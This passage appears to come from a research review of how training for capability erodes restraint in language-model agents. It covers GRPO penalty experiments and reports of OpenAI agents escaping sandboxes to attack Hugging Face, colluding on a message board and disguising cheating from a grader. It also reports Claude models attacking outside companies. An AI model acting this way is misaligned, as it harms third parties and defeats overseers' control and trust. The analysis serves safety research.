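That comparison flatters the preference-trained variant, because it shortened reasoning on the harmful requests by only 5%. TokenSkip, which removes tokens from the reasoning, cut it by 27% and lost only 3.5 points. The instruction to be concise actually made the reasoning longer, and safety fell by 5.8 points anyway. Length therefore explains little of the difference between methods. (A gap of three or four points on 400 requests could also be due to chance.)

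Preference training worked even better on two other models. In a version of DeepSeek-R1 with eight billion weights, safe responses rose from 71.5% to 82.2%, while the reasoning on harmful requests shrank from 1,378 tokens to 376. This is good evidence that a model can reason less and refuse more. It doesn't show that the shorter reasoning made the model safer, since deciding to refuse may take fewer words than working out how to comply.

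Zeng and colleagues suggest two reasons why shortening a model's reasoning can reduce safety, though they tested neither. Retraining may overwrite what the model learned about refusing, or the model may lose the steps in which it would have noticed the harm. The second is more like a soldier firing before he has seen the phone, but TokenSkip's small loss of safety is some evidence against it. The method of shortening seems to matter more than the amount.

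### Reinforcement learning on maths and code

Most of the losses so far followed training by imitation. Cho and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on harmless tasks did much less damage. Their theorem predicts no loss of safety when success and safety are independent. They compared eight fine-tuned models with the Qwen2.5 models they were built from. Six were trained by reinforcement learning, five on maths and one on code, with rewards for correct results. The other two, OpenThinker and s1.1, learned to reason about maths by imitating written solutions.

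All the models responded to 1,418 harmful prompts from five test sets. The largest set had 1,000 prompts covering many kinds of harm. The others had 178 requests for hate speech, 40 prompts on divisive topics such as immigration, 100 about physical dangers and 100 general harmful questions. One program scored each response from 0 (safe) to 4 (most harmful), and another classified it as harmful or harmless.

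The researchers compared each fine-tuned model with its own starting model on the same prompts, so that differences between starting models would not be mistaken for effects of training. After reinforcement learning, the average harmfulness score changed by −0.019 (95% confidence interval −0.040 to 0.006), and the share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points. After imitation training, the score rose by 0.83 and the share of harmful answers rose by 24.8 percentage points.

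Results for individual models on the largest test set show that the average for reinforcement learning hides some losses.

| Starting model | Further training | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning, maths | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning (GRPO), maths | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning (REINFORCE++), maths | 62.6% | 38.0% |
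| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, maths | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, maths | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitation (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitation (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |

The two large falls came from a maths model that already gave harmful answers to most of the prompts, so it had little restraint to lose. The three "Instruct" models matter more here because they had already learned to follow instructions and gave far fewer harmful answers. All three became slightly more harmful after reinforcement learning, and the increase of nearly six points in the 32-billion-weight model is too large to put down to chance. Imitation training of the same model led to increases of 18 and 40 points, so reinforcement learning did preserve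 more restraint, although "no loss" is too strong a claim.

The cause of the advantage is less clear. Different teams trained the two imitation models from the same starting model, but on different material. Nobody trained a copy by imitation on the problems that Cho and colleagues used for reinforcement learning, so the contrast may partly reflect the data. The method itself could plausibly matter too. Reinforcement learning trains the model on answers it wrote itself and penalizes drift, whereas imitation training makes it reproduce someone else's text, including habits unrelated to solving the problem.

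These results count against the idea that all training for capability destroys restraint, since the models practised harmless tasks intensively and kept most of their refusals. But the tests cover only single written replies to harmful requests. None gave a model tools, a long job or a rule that made the job harder. A model that declines to write a hateful post may still exceed a spending limit to finish its work. Reinforcement learning can also make an agent less careful within a task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) reports that an agent handling requests for medication refills asked fewer questions as its reward rose.

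## Reinforcement learning experiments in which restraint costs reward

In the maths and coding training that Cho and colleagues studied, refusing a harmful request never reduced the model's reward. At work, restraint often makes agents less successful, because asking for permission takes time and a spending limit can leave part of a job undone. Two papers from November 2026 describe agents trained on tasks designed to make safety and success conflict. Cho and colleagues' assumption that the two are independent does not hold for these tasks.

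### A cap that costs points

The main task in Shen's study is the batch of computing jobs with an unenforced cap on outside requests. To make sure that each version of the task posed a real conflict, Shen ran two reference solutions through the agent's own tools: one that met the goal within the rules, and one that broke a rule and scored higher than any rule-keeping attempt could. Shen kept only versions that had both, so the agent never had to break a rule to finish but could always score higher by breaking one. A "profitable violation" is an attempt that broke a rule and beat the best score available within the rules.

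Shen trained copies of Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO. One copy was trained only to do the task, and another lost a point for any attempt in which it broke a rule. Both copies received the cap in their instructions, but neither saw worked examples of how to stay within it. Shen then tested them on 24 tasks, once with a low cap and once with a high one, keeping everything else about each task the same.

| Result on the paired tasks | Before training | Task-only training | Training with a penalty |
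|---|---|---|---|
| Low cap: exceeded it | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Low cap: profitable violation | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Low cap: safe completion | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Low cap: real work done (1 = all of it) | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| High cap: made lawful use of the extra requests | 68.8% | 100% | 93.8% |
| High cap: real work done | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

All three versions reached the minimum goal in every low-cap attempt, so the task-only agent broke the cap to get more done, not to avoid failing.

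Because the tasks come in pairs, we can apply signal detection theory. Going past the low cap is a hit when the agent has permission and a false alarm when it does not. Before training, the agent's sensitivity was about 1.1 and its criterion was close to neutral. Task-only training raised sensitivity to about 1.6 and moved the criterion to about −1.5, so the main change was that the agent became much more inclined to go ahead, with or without permission. With the penalty, sensitivity rose to about 2.9 and the criterion stayed near neutral. The task-only figures count 48 hits out of 48 as 47.5 because the formula does not work with a perfect score.

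The penalty seems to have taught the agent to adjust its requests to the cap, rather than just making it timid. In one pair of tasks, it sent nine requests under the low cap and did 71% of the work, then sent 17 under the high cap and did all of it, without a violation in either case. This skill is narrower than a soldier's because the instructions stated the cap. "Sensitivity" here measures how far the agent acted on what it could read, whereas a soldier may have to tell a phone from a gun in poor light.

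In another of Shen's tasks, breaking the rules made the work worse. The agent repaired software and published test reports, and its score came from the reports. Under task-only training, it went from breaking the rules in one of 48 attempts to breaking them in all 48. Even in the version with looser rules, the share of repair work it actually completed fell from 93% to 21%.

### How many conflict tasks it takes

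Developers train agents on many tasks, and following the rules probably doesn't reduce the reward in most of them. Shen therefore mixed conflict tasks with ordinary ones, in which the agent had permission to use everything it needed. After equal amounts of training, an agent trained only on conflict tasks committed profitable violations in 81.3% of attempts under a low cap. An agent trained on 25% conflict tasks did so in 18.8% of attempts (nine of 48), compared with six before training.

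After 128 updates on the same 25% mixture, the rate had risen from that low figure to 97.9%. By then the agent had made 2,048 attempts at 256 different tasks, about 64 of which would have been conflict tasks. Having fewer conflict tasks delayed the loss of restraint but did not prevent it.

Ordinary tasks give little protection because, when the cap is high enough for all the work, an agent that ignores it scores as well as one that checks it. Ignoring the cap is therefore the best policy on both kinds of task, much as shooting at everything was on the TRAINFIRE range.

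The agent learned the job before it lost its restraint. At the early stage, it already did 99.9% of the work when it had permission. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* recommends stopping early in a different kind of training, and doing so here would have kept the skill and most of the restraint. But a developer who tested the agent at that stage, found it safe and kept training it would have been badly misled about the final agent.

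All of Shen's mixtures included some conflicts, so they cannot show what practice does when breaking a rule never earns reward. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) comes closer to testing this, using two models that had learned written rules of conduct before practising programming. It measures how often they cheat on programming problems whose automatic checks contradict the instructions, so that passing requires cheating. After ordinary coding practice, cheating on one group of problems fell in both models. On another group, it stayed at 0.5% in one model and rose to 6.4% in the other. After practice that rewarded cheating, the rates on that second group were 52% and 13%.

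This supports the view that incentives determine how much restraint remains. The rise to 6.4% is a slight sign that ordinary practice may do some harm.

### Penalties that come too late, or come alone

To deter a violation, a penalty has to exceed what the violation gains. In one of Shen's billing tasks, the best honest score was 0.87 and an unauthorised route earned 0.91. If no other violation scored higher, any penalty above 0.04 would have made the honest route score highest, and Shen used a penalty of 1. A fixed penalty can work here because the scores have a ceiling. As *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) points out, if the reward for a violation can grow without limit, a fixed penalty is not guaranteed to deter it.

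Even a large enough penalty may not undo a habit. Shen took an agent that had already learned to exceed the cap and continued its training, once without a penalty and once with one. It broke the rule in 44 of 48 attempts without the penalty and in 34 of 48 with it. An agent that had the penalty from the start broke the rule in 4 of 48 attempts. That agent was tested on different tasks, but the gap suggests that a penalty works much better when it is applied before the habit forms.

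GRPO's method of comparing each attempt with the average of its group may explain much of this difference, although Shen did not test this. If an agent makes eight attempts at a task and breaks the cap in all of them, each attempt and the group's average fall by one point, so the penalty cancels out. An agent that breaks the cap nine times in ten will break it in all eight attempts 43% of the time, which leaves no rule-keeping attempt to reinforce.

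*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) deals with this by adding a few scripted examples of compliance early in training. Its agents work on system administration and customer service under rules such as checking a precondition before acting. A program deducts points for the particular action that breaks a rule and adds points for the action that satisfies it. In a harder test, a model with four billion weights typed commands into a real computer system. The penalty reduced violations from 3.71 per attempt to 0.66, and productive actions rose from about four to 13. But the agent completed only about a tenth of the tasks with or without the penalty, so this test can't show whether a competent agent would keep its skill.

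Li and Shi also tried the penalty without a reward for finishing. Success fell to zero in every run, because an agent can avoid the penalty by doing nothing.

### Restraint on unfamiliar tasks

If an agent has learned only to stay under one kind of cap, its restraint should disappear when the rule changes. Shen first tested this on 24 new tasks by changing the size of the allowance and the wording of the rule. Out of 288 attempts with limited permission, the untrained agent committed 10 profitable violations, the task-only agent committed 135, and the agent trained with the penalty committed 1. Shen then set a separate allowance for each account, a kind of rule that was not used in training. The counts, in the same order, were 15, 75 and 3 out of 96.

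A test less similar to the training tasks involved publishing a finished product. After the agent got a passing report on its work, the product's owner changed the rules for testing. The work was still correct, but the report was now out of date, and a later review made the approval out of date too. The agent had to renew both before publishing. All three agents did all the real work, but the untrained agent completed the task safely in 67% of attempts, the task-only agent in 53% and the penalised agent in 89%.

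Training with request and spending caps therefore changed how the agents treated a rule about paperwork. This is the best evidence in Shen's paper that restraint, and its loss, can carry over to other kinds of task.

The effect was weaker in two other tests. When the owner also withdrew and later restored permission to use an outside company, safe completion was 42% for the untrained agent, 45% for the task-only agent and 56% for the penalised one. Shen also trained agents only on the software reports and tested them on a task with a spending limit. The untrained and penalised agents each broke the limit in 39 of 62 attempts and the task-only agent in 46, so the penalty kept training from eroding restraint but did not increase it.

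### Harm that usually does not happen

Shen's agents could read the rule they were breaking. *TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instead studies requests that look harmless but in rare cases hide a danger. In one example, a user asks an agent to remove four programs from a test system called "qa" so that engineers can rebuild it. The name leads to the test system in nine cases out of ten, but in the tenth someone has set it up wrongly and it leads to the live system, which has no backups. The request looks the same either way, but the agent has a tool to check where the name leads.

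This example comes from SafeTask, a collection of 1,295 tasks that Dong and colleagues built. The hazard is present in about 12% of attempts. The agent earns up to one point for finishing the job. In a typical task, it loses 0.05 points for each tool call and a further 0.15 for each check, and a catastrophe replaces the whole score with −0.70.

Checking reduces the agent's reward a little every time in order to avoid a rare, larger loss. Suppose a check reduces reward by 0.3, and skipping it reduces reward by 1.5 in one attempt out of ten. Skipping then reduces reward by 0.15 on average, which is less than 0.3, so a method that maximises average reward will train the agent to skip the check.

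A user who hates large losses might prefer to pay. Dong and colleagues represent such a user with a formula from economics, in which a loss hurts more than in proportion to its size. If $p$ is the chance of harm, $\Delta$ the loss and $\kappa$ the user's aversion to risk, the most this user would pay for a check is

$$\ell = \frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\!\left(1 - p + p\,e^{\kappa\Delta}\right).$$

With $\kappa = 2$, this comes to 0.53, so the user would be willing to give up 0.3. When harm is certain, as with a request to build a bomb, the formula gives the same answer as the average, and that answer is right. The two differ only when an action is usually harmless.

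Dong and colleagues chose tasks in which restraint lowered reward. They kept a SafeTask task only if acting directly scored 0.03 to 0.30 points higher on average than the best safe route. Most of the agents were also told to "do it with as few tool calls as possible". GRPO was bound to favour skipping the check under these conditions, so the experiment mainly shows how completely an agent learns to skip it and whether another method can prevent this.

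### Giving the worst attempts more weight

Their method, Tail-Aware Post-training (TAP), changes only how the software turns a group's rewards into training signals. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, and a negative result makes the attempt less likely. TAP starts from the same standardised score $z_i$ but then calculates

$$w_i = \frac{e^{-2z_i}}{\sum_j e^{-2z_j}}, \qquad \text{signal}_i = 1 - G\,w_i,$$

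where $G$ is the number of attempts in the group. The weight $w_i$ grows very quickly as the score falls, so the worst attempts dominate.

In an invented group of ten attempts, the agent acts directly in eight and checks first in two. Seven of the direct attempts succeed and one does harm. If the harmful attempt scores −0.5, the average reward is 0.79 and the standard deviation is 0.45. The last column shows what GRPO does if that attempt scores −4 instead, a penalty eight times as large.

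| Attempts | Reward | GRPO signal | TAP signal | GRPO signal, penalty × 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 act directly and succeed | 1.0 | +0.47 | +0.99 | +0.38 |
| 2 check first | 0.7 | −0.20 | +0.95 | +0.18 |
| 1 acts directly and does harm | −0.5 | −2.89 | −8.83 | −2.99 |
| Average of the 8 that act directly | 0.81 | +0.05 | −0.24 | −0.04 |

GRPO discourages checking and, on balance, slightly reinforces acting directly. TAP puts 98% of the weight on the harmful attempt, so the signal for acting directly becomes negative on average, and the two attempts that checked get almost as strong a positive signal as the direct attempts that succeeded. TAP reinforces checking without any label marking it as safe, because no attempt that checked caused harm.

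An agent that refuses or fails to finish also earns a low reward, so it cannot avoid one by doing less. A failed attempt would look good only in a group where another attempt was far worse than the rest.

Dong and colleagues standardise the rewards first because an agent's attempts become more alike as training goes on. With raw rewards, this makes the weighting fade until the method turns back into GRPO. When they left this step out, Gemma-3-4B ended up doing harm in 99.6% of risky cases on SafeTask, no better than under GRPO.

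### Results with hidden hazards

Dong and colleagues also used tasks from CAPE-Bench. *The Agent Knew* (2026) describes these as pairs that differ in one fact that decides whether the agent may go ahead, such as a line in a policy or a message from a file's owner. For each agent, the table gives the share of risky cases in which it did harm, then the share of safe cases in which it completed the task.

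| Model and tasks | Before this training: harm / completion | GRPO: harm / completion | TAP: harm / completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, CAPE-Bench | 31.2% / 64.8% | 86.3% / 85.9% | 0% / 94.9% |
| OLMo-3-7B, CAPE-Bench | 34.4% / 66.3% | 86.1% / 84.6% | 27.9% / 74.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B, CAPE-Bench | 50.6% / 85.0% | 98.6% / 98.7% | 25.4% / 96.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, SafeTask | 91.6% / 96.7% | 99.7% / 99.7% | 66.5% / 99.0% |
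| OLMo-3-7B, SafeTask | 84.8% / 88.2% | 99.3% / 98.9% | 81.6% / 94.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B, SafeTask | 78.9% / 95.9% | 99.0% / 99.5% | 56.9% / 94.8% |

GRPO made every agent better at completing tasks but also more harmful. On CAPE-Bench, TAP taught Qwen3-8B to ask for permission first in almost every attempt, which eliminated the violations and raised its task completion above the level GRPO reached. Restraint and skill also improved together in the Chicago police officers who practised looking for other explanations.

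That result covers only a narrow set of tasks. Dong and colleagues kept a task type for a model only if the untrained model sometimes took the careful route, which left four of the 16 types for Qwen3-8B. This selection is reasonable because training cannot reinforce a behavior that never appears, but it makes success more likely.

TAP worked less well on SafeTask. It reduced harm in all three models, but they still did harm in 57% to 82% of the risky cases. Before training, the agents had avoided harm in only 8% to 21% of these cases, so TAP had few careful attempts to build on. Instructing OLMo-3-7B to check before changing or deleting data, with no further training, reduced its rate of harm to 80.0%, slightly lower than TAP did.

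Repeated use also makes a rare harm more likely to happen at least once. Dong and colleagues ran each SafeTask request 16 times on Qwen3-8B at the normal hazard rate. The TAP version did harm at least once on about 60% of requests, compared with 81% for the untrained model and 87% for the GRPO version.

### Why one penalty worked and another barely did

Dong and colleagues tried to reduce harm by increasing the penalty for it. Qwen3-8B trained with GRPO still did harm in 98.6% of risky SafeTask cases when the penalty was multiplied by four, and in 94.3% when it was multiplied by eight. The other two models hardly improved either. In a typical task, the eightfold penalty should have lowered the raw average reward for acting directly by about 0.4 points, enough to put it below the reward for checking.

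GRPO's rescaling weakens the effect of a larger penalty. In the group of ten, making the penalty eight times as large changed the signal for the harmful attempt only from −2.89 to −2.99. Dong and colleagues prove that a single violation in a group of $G$ cannot have a signal below $-\sqrt{G-1}$, which is −3 for ten attempts, and *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) derives the same bound. A huge penalty also increases the standard deviation, which shrinks every other difference in the group. Checking is ahead in the last column of the example, but by only 0.22, compared with 1.19 under TAP.

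Groups in which no attempt causes harm push the model the other way, towards acting without checking. If all eight direct attempts had succeeded, GRPO would have given each of them an advantage of +0.5 and each of the two checks −2.0, however large the penalty for harm. One such group outweighs about eleven groups that include a harmful attempt under the eightfold penalty.

Harmless groups are a problem for TAP too, though Dong and colleagues say little about this. In the same harmless group, the checks are the worst attempts, so TAP gives them −3.9, which discourages checking more strongly than GRPO does. TAP therefore needs harm in nearly every group. The researchers sampled 32 attempts per request. If all 32 act directly and the hazard causes harm one time in ten, only 3% of groups are harmless. If it causes harm one time in a thousand, 97% are harmless, and TAP would teach the agent to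 skip the check. Trainers could avoid this by staging the hazard more often and adjusting the weights to match its true frequency, as Dong and colleagues did on CAPE-Bench.

Shen's penalty worked under the same rescaling because it changed the order of the attempts. Every attempt that exceeded the cap lost a point, which ranked it below the honest ones. Rescaling changes the gaps between attempts but not their order. The untrained agent also exceeded the cap in 27% of attempts, so most groups of eight would have included both attempts that exceeded it and attempts that didn't. But when a hazard is hidden, an attempt that skips the check and doesn't hit the hazard still scores higher than one that checks, however large the penalty for hitting it.

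However, a penalty can fail even when the harm is visible. Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, trained a small model to decline harmful requests made with text and images, using a penalty that grew automatically while more than 10% of answers were harmful. Under standard GRPO the penalty grew very large, yet the model gave harmful answers to 10.2% of test prompts, compared with 8.9% without the penalty. The ordinary reward already fell as answers became more harmful, so the penalty only enlarged existing differences in reward between answers, and GRPO's rescaling shrank them again.

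Han reduced the rate to 4.8% with two changes. The first was to correct a scoring program that reported that the model refused 18% of harmless requests when it actually refused 2%. This error had been pushing the model to refuse less. The second, taken from *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026), was to standardise the task reward and each penalty separately before adding them together. If developers add them before standardising, a change in one penalty also changes how much the task reward and the other penalties count.

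A growing penalty may not help when harm is rare and hidden. Dong and colleagues tested one based on the work of Girgis and colleagues, and all three models still did harm in at least 96% of risky SafeTask cases. On CAPE-Bench, harm rates ranged from 68% to 91%, well above the rates before training.

### Small models and purpose-built conflicts

These experiments show that reinforcement learning can teach an agent to break rules when doing so earns more reward. They cannot show how often rules and reward conflict in the training that companies use, because Shen discarded tasks without such a conflict, as did Dong and colleagues. Shen expects real training data to contain these conflicts and suspects that developers of large systems cannot remove them all. That is plausible, since checking uses up time in any task with a time limit, but nobody has counted the conflicts.

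The penalties in Dong and colleagues' tasks are also open to dispute. The penalty for wiping a live system with no backups was typically 0.70 points, less than the agent could earn by finishing the job. One could argue that average reward was a reasonable goal and that the designers set the penalty for disaster too low. The failure of the eightfold penalty is a good answer to this argument under GRPO, but not under a method that leaves rewards unscaled.

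TAP also depends on a level of risk aversion that Dong and colleagues chose without measuring any user's preferences. In a side experiment with American financial returns since 1927, GRPO learned to pick shares, which returned 12.2% a year on average, and TAP learned to pick short-term government debt, which returned 3.3%. Someone saving for a pension 40 years away might well prefer shares, but few people would want an agent to risk their only copy of a database, so the right level of risk aversion depends on the task.

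Most of the results come from a single training run for each method. Soubki and colleagues found that copies of one model can behave very differently under identical incentives, so some of these figures might change substantially if someone repeated the training. The large gaps between GRPO and TAP on CAPE-Bench are less likely to be due to chance than the three-point gap between TAP and the untrained OLMo-3-7B on SafeTask.

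The agents in the main experiments had four to eight billion weights, and nobody has run a matched comparison on a frontier model. Developers have recorded rule-breaking in much larger models, but it is hard to tell how much of it came from incentives like these without comparing copies trained on different rewards. A stronger model might read a cap more reliably, or suspect that "qa" leads to the wrong system before it deletes anything. It might also find profitable violations that the software does not log, which a penalty could not discourage.

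## What developers recorded in frontier models

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had attacked external organisations during tests of their hacking skills. Nobody had told the agents to attack real targets. These models were far more capable than the small ones that Shen and Dong and colleagues trained, and their developers had not deliberately put rules in conflict with reward. The developers' reports can therefore show whether restraint also fails outside experiments designed to create that conflict, though they can't isolate a cause as cleanly as those experiments can.

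### Tasks that nobody had solved

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Each task names one flaw in the program, and under the instructions an agent would fail if it got in any other way. The agents were supposed to work alone and without the internet. Some escaped their isolated environments and compromised part of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI, most of this was done by a research model that it never meant to release, and the rest by GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

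To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that protect its products. The agents had no filter to block dangerous work, no second model to review risky actions, and none of the instructions OpenAI gives its coding agent to stay within bounds. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI added the coding agent's usual instructions and software, and models compromised systems outside their task at less than 1% of the earlier rate. OpenAI reports only the combined effect, so it is unclear how much the instructions contributed. Either way, the models could hold back, much as Hahm and colleagues' fine-tuned agents refused again once their responses began with a suitable sentence.

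No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised to reach one another. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of the target programs are impossible to break into through the specified flaw. That is more than the 22% left unsolved, so if both figures are right, models had presumably solved some of these tasks by another route.

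Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. Long effort might weaken restraint, or it might just give agents more time to come across the board. The figures don't show which explanation is right. Agents stop when they solve their tasks, so those stuck on unsolved tasks had the most time to look around. If an agent never found the board, its staying off isn't evidence of restraint.

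### What the agents wrote while they did it

Two researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and written reasoning. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used the board, and about 700 joined the attack. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part.

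In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, METR often found agents writing that the attack was outside their task, and found none that mistook it for part of the test. One agent gave its reasons for continuing as "task impossible, peers doing it."

A few agents held back. One called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept its stolen access but decided against restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. An agent that wanted to email the owner of a private dataset asked the board first, and another agent vetoed the email because it would mean manipulating a real person. The agent that vetoed it was apparently the one that had opened the way into Hugging Face. So these models still had limits, but those limits often didn't stop them from breaking into another company's computers. METR also searched its full set of about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human.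 It found between three and six, and none of them did.

The agents had concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that an automated grader would read their transcripts and reject any answer they got by cheating, but OpenAI ran no such check. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the hidden text for any task, and they could have submitted it for full marks. Instead, to avoid losing marks, they spent days looking for ways to make the cheating look legitimate. At least 96 transcripts contain outputs that the agents falsified as small trials. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 appeared to be seeking information about the grader or access to it.

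Expecting a penalty for breaking the rule therefore led agents to look for ways around the penalty. This is what one would fear from a reward seeker. It also fits the experimental finding by Højmark and colleagues that later versions of o3 sided more often with their grader. However, some agents volunteered for trials that were likely to end their own attempt, because the result might help the others. A model that cared only about its own score would not do that. This may be because OpenAI trains its models to cooperate in some settings, but investigating the cause was outside METR's remit.

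OpenAI limited METR's investigation to seven questions and to the weeks up to 13 July. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says the report notes any omission important to its conclusions. METR could not run the main model. It also had too much material to read, so it gave most of the text to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and noticed that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The large counts are probably sound because the messages and transcripts survive, but the finer judgments about motive deserve less trust.

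### Rule-breaking that training had rewarded

METR's agreement with OpenAI also excluded the question of how training had produced such agents, so the evidence on that comes from OpenAI alone. After the incident, OpenAI searched the records of the training runs behind the main model. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It obtained the original, copied it exactly and was rewarded. Another agent had to make a social media post show a particular update time, but the site had no way to set one. The agent took control of the computer it was running on, changed the time and was also rewarded.

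OpenAI found that this kind of out-of-bounds probing became more common over part of one training run. Cheating in general also rose, mostly by looking up answers on public websites or in a project's history. Shen produced this pattern on purpose in a small model, but here it appeared in a system that could break into a company.

This evidence is weaker than Shen's. OpenAI looked at these runs because the resulting model had already misbehaved, and it had no comparison model trained on the same tasks without the faulty rewards. Probing could also rise because an agent gets better at finding ways out or keeps going for longer, even if it is no more willing to use them. The trend was also not uniform, since unauthorised communication between agents stayed about as common throughout the run, although the more serious kind, such as passing data to one another, rose sharply.

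Impossible tasks appeared in training as well as in the test. On 8 May, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using documents it couldn't open. It reasoned at length, then tried and failed to reach the internet. Four days later, an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note where others might see it: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" OpenAI set these tasks unintentionally. It says it can't ensure that every problem has an honest solution, because there are so many tasks and so much unstable equipment.

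Shen suspected that developers could not remove every conflict between rules and reward from training, and OpenAI's account supports this. A broken link is enough to create such a conflict, because an agent that gives up earns nothing, while one that finds a forbidden workaround may earn the reward. OpenAI does not say how many of its tasks were broken in this way, so it's hard to judge how much of the rise in probing these tasks caused.

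### Claude on the open internet

Anthropic eventually found four incidents, involving four models and seven test runs. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must find a secret text on a fictional company's computers. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up gave it to them. They were not told which systems they were allowed to touch. Restraint in these tests therefore mostly meant not harming the wrong target, whereas ExploitGym's agents broke a stated rule.

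Anthropic describes two faults in the models' behavior. The first, which it calls "recklessness", is a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could lead to harm. The second, which it calls "biased reasoning", is reading evidence selectively, in ways that justify what the model is already doing.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, where 15 outside systems installed it, and then entered a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote that the internet around it was a simulation. Anthropic later showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about 1% of the time, though the two figures are not quite comparable because it had often not raised the question at all. The model could tell real systems from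 simulated ones, but it hardly used that ability during the task.

The researchers also restarted Mythos 5 from points in the transcript after changing what it had just seen. When it was about to commit to the malicious package, clearer signs of a real network raised the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It went ahead just as often, in roughly 45% of runs, which in signal detection terms means its criterion for acting was very loose. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs.

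Claude Opus 4.7 failed differently. It recognised that its target was a real company, but because the company shared a name with the fictional one, the model assumed it had agreed to take part.

| What Opus 4.7 saw before its next move | Runs in which it acted against the real company |
|---|---|
| The original transcript | 69% |
| Further proof that the company was real | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% |
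| A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Opus 4.7 thus respected a refusal of permission when it saw one, which is good evidence that it had kept some restraint. Most of the actions it still took on the company's system after the notice only read pages or data. But a company that has never heard of the exercise has no reason to put up a notice, and the model raised the question of whether it had permission in only 1.5% of re-runs.

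### Agents that could not give up

Persistence is useful in an agent because many hard problems are solved only after repeated failure. In two of the four incidents, it became a problem once the model could no longer reach its target. In one, the test software shut down an internal research model's target machine on schedule. The model searched for the machine and broke into a neighbouring system that belonged to someone else. In the other, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target, recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to quit, but a fault in Anthropic's software caused the command to be ignored. The model tried to quit seven more times and attacked a third party between attempts.

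That last case can't fairly be blamed on persistence alone, because the software left the model no way to stop. To test the effect of an exit, Anthropic added an instruction telling the internal research model that it could end a broken task with a valid reason and without penalty. How readily the model stopped then depended on how far it had already gone. When restarted from the moment it found its target gone, it quit within four turns in every run. When restarted from the later stage at which it was debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns in only 40% of runs.

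Mythos 5 showed a similar effect with a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope.

| Turns between the reminder and the harmful step | Runs in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One | 55% |
| Two | 45% |
| Three | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this momentum. Three turns of the model's own activity undid more than half of the reminder's effect. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the incidents involving Opus 4.7 and the internal research model. Takehi and colleagues found a milder effect in models that answered questions about pictures, which refused more often when the original request was repeated just before the answer. A model that passes a test of restraint on the first step of a job may therefore fail it on the five-hundredth, without further training.

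### Eight models on the same tests

Anthropic then simulated these situations and tested eight of its models in them. An automated auditor played the part of the outside world and tried to draw out bad behavior. In the hacking exercise, the only solution was outside the systems the model was permitted to use. "Severe harm" in this exercise included planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's systems, and Anthropic reports the rates out of 150 runs. In the other test, agents had ordinary programming and data tasks that they could not finish without probing or breaking out of their sandbox, the isolated environment they worked in.

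| Model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave its sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Restraint neither declined nor improved steadily as capability increased across the eight models. Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic calls the most capable, never tried to leave its sandbox, and it did severe harm less than half as often as Mythos 5. But it did severe harm more often than Opus 4.6, an older and weaker model. The two tests also rank the models differently. Sonnet 4.6 was the most likely to try to leave its sandbox but did severe harm less often than most, so a single score for restraint would hide that difference.

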